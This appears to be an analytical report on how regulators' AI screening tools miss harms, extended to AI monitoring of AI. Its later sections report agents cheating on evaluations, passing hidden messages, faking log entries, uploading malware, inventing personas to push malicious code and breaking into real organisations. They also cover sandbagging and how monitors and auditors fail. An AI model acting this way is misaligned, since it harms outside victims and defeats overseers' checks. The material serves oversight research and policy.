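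The FDA began using a tool based on these reports in June 2024, according to *FAR-based Facility Signal Detection Tool*, an inventory entry from its parent agency, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS). The tool identifies clusters of problems among flagged signals. Staff review the clusters and can open an inspection. Another HHS entry, *AI Tool for Risk-based FAR Review & Decision Support*, describes a related tool that sorts the reports into low, medium and high risk. The inventory form had four options for a tool's impact: rights-impacting, safety-impacting, both or neither. Both tools were listed as "Neither".

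At the time, OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, the memo that M-25-21 later replaced, set minimum practices for AI that affected rights or safety, including real-world testing, independent evaluation and ongoing monitoring. The answer "Neither" exempted the FDA's tools from these practices. The FDA may have done some of this work anyway, but according to both entries, documentation of the training and evaluation data was only partly complete, and staff elsewhere in the agency had only limited documentation to review.

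The classification doesn't seem to have changed in substance. M-25-21 merged the two labels into "high-impact", and HHS gave the new label to two of its nearly 450 AI uses in 2025, according to FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS’s AI uses are ‘high impact’*. Neither belonged to the FDA, so the two FDA tools remain outside the stricter category if the agency still uses them.

There is a reasonable case for leaving the two tools out. They set the order in which staff read reports, and neither can close a factory or approve a drug. Without them, staff might read the reports in a worse order. If every sorting tool required a full impact assessment, agencies might abandon some useful ones.

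But this argument doesn't account for the reports that nobody reads. Suppose 1,000 reports arrive, a tool rates 100 of them as high-risk, and staff have time to read only those 100 and decide what to do about them. The other 900 go unread because of the tool's ratings, so those ratings are a principal basis for inaction, even though a person made every visible decision. If one of the 900 concerns a factory that is shipping contaminated injections, the effect on safety could be severe.

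The answer therefore depends on what happens to low-ranked cases. If reviewers read all 1,000 reports promptly and the tool only adds a comment, "Neither" is defensible. The FDA's entry for the risk-sorting tool mentions a "Human-in-the-Loop" but not whether reviewers read the reports the tool rates as low-risk. OMB could require agencies to state in every inventory entry whether a person examines the cases a tool ranks low, and how soon.

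Another option is to replace the "principal basis" test with one based on whether AI is part of the decision-making process at all. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on AI policy in the Biden White House, told FedScoop that this would be easier to determine. The broader test would cover nearly every screening tool, as well as some trivial ones, so OMB would need to set lighter duties for tools that can do little harm.

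### How agencies apply the label

Agencies differ widely in how often they label their AI high-impact. The counts in the next table come from AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, which draws on OMB's data for 2025.

| Agency | AI uses reported | High-impact | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Credit Union Administration | 6 | 5 | 83% |
| Veterans Affairs | 367 | 215 | 59% |
| Justice | 314 | 114 | 36% |
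| Homeland Security | 238 | 55 | 23% |
| Environmental Protection Agency | 29 | 2 | 7% |
| Agriculture | 162 | 4 | 2% |
| Health and Human Services | 447 | 2 | 0.4% |

Some of the variation is legitimate, since a chatbot that drafts emails is less dangerous than software that influences medical care. But the figure for HHS is surprisingly low for a department that regulates food and medicines. M-25-21 presumes that AI is high-impact when it is a principal basis for decisions in certain areas, including safety-critical functions of "food safety mechanisms". The FDA's newer import models might qualify because they recommend which products to test for hazards such as salmonella, though the agency could reply that officers make the final decision.

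Agencies can overrule the presumption if they document why. They did so for 110 uses in 2025, often on the grounds that the AI was not a principal basis for a decision, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Several agencies changed their inventories around the April 2026 deadline, and some removed the high-impact label from certain uses. They may have been correcting mistakes, but they also no longer had to follow the high-impact rules for those uses. In August 2026, the government's personnel office advised that AI that helps evaluate job applicants is probably not high-impact either (FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026)).

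The label doesn't guarantee that the public will learn how well a tool performs, either. AI Analytics found that 318 of the 445 high-impact entries (71%) had no information about testing before deployment. Another 82 listed it as in progress, and only 45 listed it as in place. Some of the 318 systems may have been tested, but outsiders can't tell which.

### British records and the EU's list

British government policy requires departments to publish transparency records for algorithmic tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public. The Food Standards Agency's record for its abandoned hygiene model names the responsible official, the supplier, the type of model and the three data sources, which is more than the FDA's inventory entries provide. It also lists four risks: misuse of personal information, bias in the model, bias among inspectors who see its predictions, and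 too much or too little trust in the tool. It doesn't separately list the risk that the model will wrongly rate a kitchen as safe.

The agency repeated its impact assessments every 10 to 12 weeks but said it could not share them because they contained confidential information. Readers can tell that the agency considered bias, but not what it found. The ASA, an industry body that is not required to produce such a record, has disclosed more about misses. It published an estimate that its alcohol model caught 65% of problem ads.

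The EU's AI Act is a law rather than a policy, and it sets stricter duties for high-risk systems. Developers must declare a system's accuracy and say how they measured it. Public bodies that use such systems must assess the effects on fundamental rights and register their use. But the Act doesn't require every developer to report sensitivity, so an agency could know a tool's accuracy without knowing its miss rate.

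Most regulators' screening tools seem to fall outside the Act's high-risk list. The list covers areas such as policing, migration, welfare benefits and exam marking, but does not mention choosing which food shipments or restaurants to inspect. The Act's preamble also says that AI used for administrative proceedings by tax and customs authorities should not count as high-risk law enforcement AI. Germany's KIVI is harder to classify, because media authorities pass some of the posts it finds to the police.

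The high-risk duties were originally due to apply to the listed areas from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027. Under the original text, public authorities have until August 2030 to make existing systems comply. These dates probably make no difference to a tool that ranks food imports.

### Regulators ask more of companies

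FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) is draft guidance on how companies should show that their AI can be trusted when they use it to produce evidence about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. Faegre Drinker's *FDA Issues Detailed Guidance for Biopharma Industry* (2025) describes the guidance's seven steps, which run from defining the question and the model's role to deciding whether the model is good enough for that role. In the third step, the company assesses risk based on how much the model influences a decision and how bad a wrong decision would be.

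In one of the FDA's examples, a company is testing a drug that can cause a life-threatening reaction. It wants to use AI to identify trial participants at low risk of the reaction, so that they can go home instead of staying in hospital for monitoring. The FDA treats this as a high-risk use because a patient whom the model wrongly labels low-risk could have the reaction at home, without medical help nearby. The same reasoning applies to a factory that the FDA's own AI wrongly labels low-risk, although the harm is less direct.

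The draft also mentions sensitivity and false-negative counts among the measures companies could report. It isn't binding, and it doesn't cover AI used only for a company's internal efficiency. But the FDA's guidance for makers of diagnostic tests, described earlier, takes a similar approach to missed cases, so the agency clearly knows how to ask about them.

The FDA also holds companies responsible for mistakes their AI makes. After the FDA sent a warning letter to a drug manufacturer that had relied on an AI tool, Morgan Lewis' *FDA's Warning Letter Suggests Growing Scrutiny of AI Overreliance* (2026) advised companies that they remain fully responsible for what AI produces, including omissions. M-25-21 sets a weaker requirement for agencies, that a named official sign to accept the risk of each high-impact use.

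In drug safety, the international report *Artificial Intelligence in Pharmacovigilance* offers advice that both regulators and companies could follow, though no regulator has to. Its principles include human oversight, transparency, accountability, and "validity & robustness". CIOMS's slides, *AI in pharmacovigilance*, compare these principles with those of governments and international bodies. The report's advice on test sets and the consequences of each kind of error is more useful for finding misses than anything in M-25-21.

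The difference in treatment is partly justified. A drug company profits if its product looks safe, so the FDA has good reason to demand evidence. But a regulator also has an interest in making its tool look good, and the public can't switch to another regulator.

### Who looks from outside?

Auditors often start with an agency's inventory, which may be incomplete. The inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) found 66 AI uses that the department listed internally but omitted from its public inventory without formal justification (EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain*). The FBI has 139 approved uses, more than double the number in its public inventory (FedScoop's *AI use case inventory*).

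California had a similar problem. State agencies report each year on their "high-risk" decision systems, and in 2025 they reported none. A year later they reported six, including some they should have listed before, according to Khari Johnson's *California admits using high-risk AI* (2026). The 2025 count reflected how agencies filled in the form more than which systems they used.

National auditors can check such lists, but a complete list may still be uninformative. In 2024, GAO found that DHS did not verify whether entries in its inventory were correctly characterised. Nextgov's *DHS inventory of AI systems for cybersecurity is ‘not accurate’* (2024) reported that one of the two cybersecurity entries wasn't really AI. In February 2026, GAO found that the department's new inventory contained the required information. This was progress, but GAO did not establish whether any of the systems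 worked.

For example, the inventory covers Mobile Fortify, an app that immigration officers use to match faces and fingerprints against government records. The immigration agency says it does not own, train, test or evaluate the models behind the app. EconoTimes reports that when asked about monitoring for harms, the department answered that "sufficient monitoring protocols have been established" but gave no results or error rate. An entry can therefore pass an audit for completeness without giving the public enough information to judge the tool.

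M-25-21 also omits the previous memo's explicit requirement that agencies assess whether AI performed worse for some demographic groups. Agencies therefore have less reason to check whether a tool misses more harm in some neighbourhoods than in others.

Legislatures can get documents that no inventory would contain, such as the emails about masking that a Senate subcommittee released. But politicians choose which failures to pursue and may draw conclusions the documents don't support. Outside researchers can be more systematic, but they need data. Under M-25-21, agencies should publish their custom AI code where practicable, with several exceptions. The FDA's entries for the two drug-quality tools list custom code for both but don't link to it.

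US courts can do little about harms that a regulator's tool misses. M-25-21 states that it creates no rights for the public, so a patient can't sue to enforce it. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), a case about the FDA, the Supreme Court held that courts generally can't review an agency's decision not to take enforcement action. People are more likely to win when they object to what a tool flags. Campaigners worried about surveillance sued the Dutch government over SyRI, a system for detecting welfare fraud. In 2020, a court stopped the government from using it, partly because the state had disclosed too little about how it worked.

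All of these outsiders need records of what the tool did. The US National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* says that whether AI material is a federal record depends partly on whether an agency relied on it for a decision. It also allows agencies to destroy some "transitory" records once they no longer need them. A low score that led to no action could look unimportant, but an auditor would need it to confirm years later that the tool missed a harm. Agencies should keep scores for cases they pass as well as those they flag.

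### Would publishing a miss rate help offenders?

As with financial surveillance, details of how a screening tool works can help offenders more than its overall miss rate can. If a food agency revealed that its tool never flagged firms with five clean years, a dishonest supplier could ship through such a firm and be fairly confident of avoiding inspection.

A published miss rate could still affect whether someone tries to cheat. Suppose a supplier gains $50,000 from each adulterated shipment that gets through and loses $200,000 if the authorities catch it. Ignoring any moral qualms, cheating pays if the chance of being caught is below

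50,000 / (50,000 + 200,000) = 20%

If the regulator announced that it caught 60% of such shipments, it would deter a supplier who had guessed 10%, but announcing 15% might encourage one who had guessed 30%. The relevant figure is the share that the whole system catches, not the tool's sensitivity alone. Secrecy therefore helps most when enforcement is weaker than people believe, which is also when the public has most reason to know the true figure.

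Publishing separate detection rates for each type of problem is riskier. The FDA's field results imply that, among the products it sampled, its models caught about 71% of the spoiled seafood but only about 15% of the seafood with illegal antibiotics. The second figure might encourage fish farmers who use banned drugs. But the public could use it to press for more antibiotic tests, and the FDA has already published the numbers needed to calculate it.

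The secrecy argument is also weaker for accidents, because a supplier who doesn't know that a shipment contains salmonella has no tactics to change. A regulator could publish its overall miss rate and its miss rates for hazards that are mostly accidental. It could give auditors the breakdown for deliberate offences in confidence, then publish it once staff had fixed the worst gaps. M-25-21 would not prevent this, because its exception for risks to an agency's operations applies to releasing code, not error rates.

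## What does this imply for using AI to oversee AI?

AI companies and public bodies increasingly use AI to check other AI systems, but they know little about how much these checks miss. Most of the lessons from food, medicines and finance carry over. The main difference is that a model, unlike a food shipment, may behave better when it recognises a test. But AI systems can also leave a detailed log of their actions, so investigators can later check cases that nobody flagged.

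In 2026, AI agents attacked real organisations during cybersecurity tests by OpenAI, Anthropic and a UK government institute. None of the three had a monitor reading these agents' logs in real time, so the incidents don't show an AI monitor missing harm. They are still good evidence of who notices when an AI system does something harmful.

### How AI checks AI

The simplest checker is a grader, a model that scores another model's answer against instructions. A monitor reads the log of an agent (an AI system that works through a task in many steps) and flags steps such as cheating or breaking into a computer. An auditing agent questions a model to find out whether anything is wrong with it, often without a specific problem to look for.

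Public bodies use monitors mainly to check their own tests of AI models. In a 2025 case study by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), agents based on nine models attempted 71 hacking tasks ten times each, producing 6,390 logs. AISI has since worked with Meridian Labs to build a free tool that can scan thousands of logs at once. Users can check its accuracy against examples that people have labelled, according to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Scout*.

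The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has a similar system, which it describes in *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025). Three models check each log against a list of known ways to cheat, with an "other" category for anything else. Each model gives a confidence score from 1 to 10, and CAISI counts only cases with an average score of at least 5 in its published results.

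Averaging reduces false alarms but can cause misses. Suppose one reviewer is certain and gives a 10, while the other two notice nothing. If CAISI counts those two as zeros, the average is 3.3 and the cheating goes unreported. CAISI could catch these cases by investigating whenever any one reviewer was confident, but it would then have more false alarms.

The EU's AI Office has stronger legal powers. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act against developers, and the European Commission can fine them up to 3% of yearly sales (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). But the Commission says that in its inquiries into the 2026 incidents, it has so far only asked the companies for information.

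### What the flags leave out

In July 2026, AISI published results from a monitor that looks for cheating by AI models in tests of hacking ability. Cheating includes searching the internet for the answer and attacking the software that runs the test. Every model in the analysis tried to cheat at least some of the time, according to AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*.

Staff revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms. They also ran it on cheating they had found by hand to estimate its miss rate, though the published account doesn't give the figure. This was a sensible check, but it probably underestimates the miss rate because it includes only cheating that people could spot. AISI says the monitor may miss some cases and calls its results lower bounds.

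That caveat matters for one of the main findings, that more capable models didn't clearly cheat more or less than others. Suppose a weaker model cheats in 125 of 1,000 runs and the monitor catches 80% of them. A stronger model cheats in 200 of 1,000 runs, but in ways that are harder to detect, so the monitor catches only 50%. The monitor would flag 100 runs for each model, and the two would appear to cheat equally often. AISI warns that more capable models may find ways to cheat that are harder to detect. It could test for this by having people read a random sample of unflagged logs from each model.

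Asking the models is no substitute, because they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time and often didn't mention it in their chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces as it works.

AI can also refuse to read the evidence. After agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, its staff tried to analyse the attacker's log with leading commercial models. The providers' safety filters blocked the requests because the log contained real attack commands, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Staff switched to a model they could run on their own computers. They noticed the refusals because they were doing the analysis themselves. An automated system that treated a refusal as "nothing to report" could miss some of the most dangerous logs.

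### Auditors tested on planted faults

The best figures on sensitivity come from models that researchers have deliberately given a fault, the AI equivalent of planted test cases.

*Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes one such model. Anthropic researchers trained it on documents describing errors in the software that scores models during training, then trained it to exploit some of those errors. It also exploited others that it had encountered only in the documents. Four teams of people investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three discovered the objective.

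Anthropic then built three AI agents to do this kind of work, described in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025). An investigator agent tried to work out what was wrong with a model that had a hidden goal. It succeeded in 13% of attempts under realistic conditions, according to a summary of the paper. Techzine reported that combining the findings of several agents raised the detection rate to as much as 42%.

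Much of that improvement could come from trying again. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in four would be 43%. But someone would still have to recognise the right answer among the wrong ones, and repetition wouldn't help an agent that made the same mistake every time.

The other two agents worked on ten versions of a Claude model, each with hidden instructions that gave it a bad habit such as flattery. One built tests for a habit that researchers described to it, and succeeded 88% of the time, according to *Automated AI Alignment Auditing*. The other had open-ended conversations with the models and identified seven of the ten habits, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic unveils auditing agents to test for AI misalignment*.

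Seven out of ten is consistent with a true sensitivity of about 35% to 93%. Both agents also struggled to detect subtle habits, such as self-promotion and deliberately doing poor research. The second is especially worrying if companies want to rely on AI for safety research, since a model with that habit could weaken the work without anyone noticing.

The 88% is also a poor guide to how well an auditor would do on a new model. The agent with that score was told which habit to look for, and a regulator examining a new model usually wouldn't know. An agent could be very good at testing for flattery and still never test for something worse.

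A later project, *AuditBench* (2026), planted faults through training instead of instructions. It trained an openly available model, Llama 3.3 70B, to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as secret loyalty to a country. Some of these behaviours appear only in particular situations, which makes them more like the faults that an ordinary test would miss.

According to Anthropic, the project's auditing agent investigates each model 16 times with each set of tools. It can end each investigation with up to ten guesses about the planted fault, and another AI model decides whether any of them is right. This is a generous measure of sensitivity, because the agent counts as successful even if nine of its ten guesses are wrong. Someone auditing a real model wouldn't know which guess to believe, or whether the model had a hidden fault at all. Tests of auditors should therefore include some models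 with no planted fault, to see how often the auditor reports one anyway.

### Two monitors can miss the same thing

A developer might add a second monitor to catch what the first one misses. Suppose that each misses 10% of harmful actions. If their misses are independent, both will miss only 1% of harmful actions (10% of 10%). If their misses are correlated, the result is worse. Let *p* be each monitor's miss rate and *r* the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if the monitors always miss the same actions. Then

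chance that both miss = *p*² + *r* × *p*(1 − *p*)

If two monitors each miss 10% of harms and their misses have a correlation of 0.5, both would miss 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09, or 5.5%, of harms. The second monitor would then catch 45% of the harms the first one misses, compared with 90% if their misses were independent.

The developer could easily overlook the problem. Out of 1,000 harmful actions, each monitor would flag 900, and both would flag the same 855. The capture-recapture formula, which assumes the monitors' detections are independent, estimates the total as 900 × 900 / 855, or about 947. Since the monitors found 945 different harmful actions between them, the developer would conclude that they had missed about two, when they had actually missed 55.

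There is good evidence that language models make similar mistakes. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Goel and colleagues had models judge answers from dozens of others. The judges tended to favour models similar to themselves. The study also found that more capable models tended to make more similar mistakes.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) used a simpler measure, how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. On one set of questions, they did so 60% of the time. With four options, models picking wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. The overlap was greater between models from the same developer and between more accurate models. Choosing the two most accurate monitors could therefore give less protection than their separate scores suggest.

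These results don't give a value of *r* for monitors. A monitor usually gives a yes-or-no answer, so two monitors that both miss an action always give the same wrong answer, and this measure of overlap would be 100% for any pair. According to the second paper, some questions are also harder than others, and some wrong answers are closer to being right. Part of the similarity may therefore come from the questions rather than from a flaw the models share. This makes little difference for oversight, though, because a harmful action that is hard for every monitor to recognise will still get through.

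*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is a more recent example. OpenAI let the three investigators, two of whom work for the AI evaluation organisation METR, study the logs of the Hugging Face attack. There was far too much for them to read on their own, so they used copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack, to help read the logs.

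These AI readers often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose log they read. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose malicious code with an innocent-sounding description. The AI reader's account didn't make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators had another AI reader check the case, it suggested that the first account might have overstated how bad the behaviour was. The investigators saw no specific evidence that either reader was lying, but they couldn't rule it out.

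One case can't show how common such errors are, or whether a different company's model would have done better. But using a different model is an obvious precaution, and AISI's software lets evaluators choose one. A check that doesn't use a language model, such as an alarm for unusual network traffic, would probably have even less in common with the first monitor.

### Models that recognise a test

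Suppose a model does something harmful in 10% of its real work. It recognises 80% of tests and behaves perfectly in those, so it does something harmful in only 2% of tests. After 10,000 tests, the developer would estimate the rate at 2%, give or take 0.3 percentage points. More tests would narrow the margin but wouldn't bring the estimate closer to 10%.

One remedy is to make tests more realistic. Anthropic measured how often an AI judge mistook the log of a test for the log of real work. In tests for cheating on coding tasks, the rate rose from 4.6% to 32.8% when the auditing agent that ran the tests had access to real instructions, tools and code. If the judge was choosing between one test log and one real log, a perfect imitation would fool it 50% of the time, so it could still recognise the improved tests fairly often.

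The judge isn't the model under test, so these figures don't show how often the tests fooled that model or changed its behaviour. Anthropic also found that when a scenario was sufficiently dangerous or implausible, the task itself revealed that it was a test, even in a realistic setting, so tests for the worst harms may be the least reliable.

In the 2026 incidents, models made the opposite mistake, taking real computers for part of a test. Anthropic says in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that it had told Claude models they were in a simulation with no internet access. The models were online because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the firm that provided the test environment.

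In one test, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malware to a public library of Python software. Early on, it reasoned that this would not be acceptable on the real internet, but it then decided that it was in a simulation after all, partly because the computers' date was in 2026. An older model, Claude Opus 4.7, realised it had broken into a real company and carried on, while a newer research model stopped when it worked out that its target was real.

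Anthropic considers these incidents mainly an operational failure, which is reasonable given what it had told the models. But the incidents also show the danger of judging a model by its stated intentions. A monitor that relied on Mythos 5's reasoning might have treated the malware as part of a game, whereas one that checked only the model's actions would have detected an upload to a public website.

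Recognising a test can therefore bias a model's results in either direction. In September 2026, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra attempted unauthorised attacks on software in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. The real risk is higher than the test suggests if the model recognised some simulations and held back, and lower if it attacked more freely because it thought nothing was real.

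Random checks of logs from real work avoid this problem, as long as the model can't tell which logs someone will read. The company also has to share those logs, since a public body normally sees only its own tests.

### Who noticed the 2026 incidents first?

Outsiders noticed only one of the three sets of break-ins before the organisation that was running the tests.

| Tests run by | Attacks on outsiders | Who discovered them | When |
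|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Main attack, 11–13 July | Hugging Face, the main victim | By 16 July |
| Anthropic | From April | Anthropic, from old logs | 23–24 July |
| AISI | 25–28 July | AISI's security team | 28 July |

OpenAI had several warnings before the attack on Hugging Face. Its agents were supposed to work separately, but they found a way to leave each other messages in a shared software store. OpenAI says in its technical report on the incident that an internal team saw an agent using this message board in late May, around the time agents first used the store to reach the internet.

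On 27 June, a security tool flagged suspicious activity, and staff traced it to agents taking a hacking test. The on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to be stopped. On 5 July, after the software store crashed, OpenAI discovered that agents had taken control of the store. OpenAI made some fixes and resumed testing on 7 July.

According to Wijk and colleagues, about 700 agents then took part in the attack on Hugging Face. They seem to have been looking mainly for information on how the test was scored, so that they could cheat. Hugging Face detected the break-in with AI that sorts through security alerts, but didn't know whose agents were responsible. OpenAI connected the agents to the break-in on 20 July, after finding stolen credentials that Hugging Face had already replaced.

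The victim's AI caught the attack. At OpenAI, as at the SEC in the Madoff case, the main failure was how staff responded to warnings.

Anthropic reviewed its logs because of OpenAI's disclosure, and found that its models had broken into three organisations. It reached two of them, and neither had noticed the break-in. The public software library had automatically removed Claude's malware after about an hour, but by then 15 computers had downloaded and run it, including one belonging to a security company that scans such software for malware.

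AISI caught its incident because an agent had sent data through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs, including an attempt to slip malicious code into a public software project. The agent invented several people to argue for the code, but the project's human maintainer rejected it. AISI says its general security monitoring caught the activity after the fact, and a monitor built to watch the test could have caught it sooner.

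Hugging Face noticed the attack on it, much as patients and doctors notice when food makes people ill, and the maintainer did something similar. But Hugging Face is a technology company with its own AI for detecting attacks, and the two organisations that Anthropic reached show how easily a less alert victim can miss one. Some harms, such as a model cheating on a safety test or doing slightly worse research than it could, have no obvious victim, so there may be nobody to complain.

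None of these accounts describes a regulator discovering an incident. The AI Office sent questions to OpenAI and Anthropic in October, after deciding that the documents the companies had volunteered were insufficient, according to a Euronews report relayed by Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). The questions covered security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor use of their models. Stanciuc reported on 6 December that the Commission was still assessing the replies and that formal investigations could begin that month or in January. Some lawyers doubt that the AI Act applies, because it exempts research.

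### Going back through the logs

A company can search old logs for a problem it has only just thought of, but nobody can test a shipment of shrimp after people have eaten it. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and identified all three incidents within a day of starting. They involved only six runs, or about one in 23,500. A random sample of 2,000 runs would have had only about an 8% chance of including any of the six.

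Searching every log is therefore much better than random checks for finding rare, serious incidents, but it finds only what the search can recognise. Anthropic hasn't given an estimate of how many similar runs its review might have missed. To estimate this, it could plant logs of simulated break-ins among the real ones and count how many the search finds.

The log may also be incomplete or false. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 logs from the Hugging Face incident, which they estimate covered a little over 90% of the relevant agents' activity on the message board. In at least 96 of the logs, an agent had made it look as if it had run one command when it had run another. All the fakes the investigators found were small and obvious tests of the technique. But the AI that searched for them missed some cases the investigators already knew about, and more skilful fakes would be harder to find.

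Companies can reduce this risk by keeping a copy of each log where the agents can't reach it. The copy could still contain false information, because the agents in this case had changed the system that ran their commands. Separate records of network traffic would help investigators check whether the log was accurate.

Rereading logs also takes a lot of work. The investigators used roughly $400,000 of computing credits in six days, or about $300 per log, and still had to trust AI summaries they couldn't fully check. The case was unusually complicated, and most logs would cost far less to review. But a regulator that asked companies for all their logs would need a lot of computing power and people who could tell when the AI readers were wrong.

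OpenAI has used old logs to argue that its monitoring is now much better. It says its current monitor, which reads the models' reasoning and actions, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This is plausible, since the agents often wrote openly about what they were doing. But the replay covers only one incident, and OpenAI says hindsight helped it improve its detection of this kind of behaviour.

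OpenAI now also expects on-call teams to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious flag is a false alarm. That rule might have stopped the test on 27 June. It will be harder to follow if most alerts are false, because each pause interrupts someone's research.
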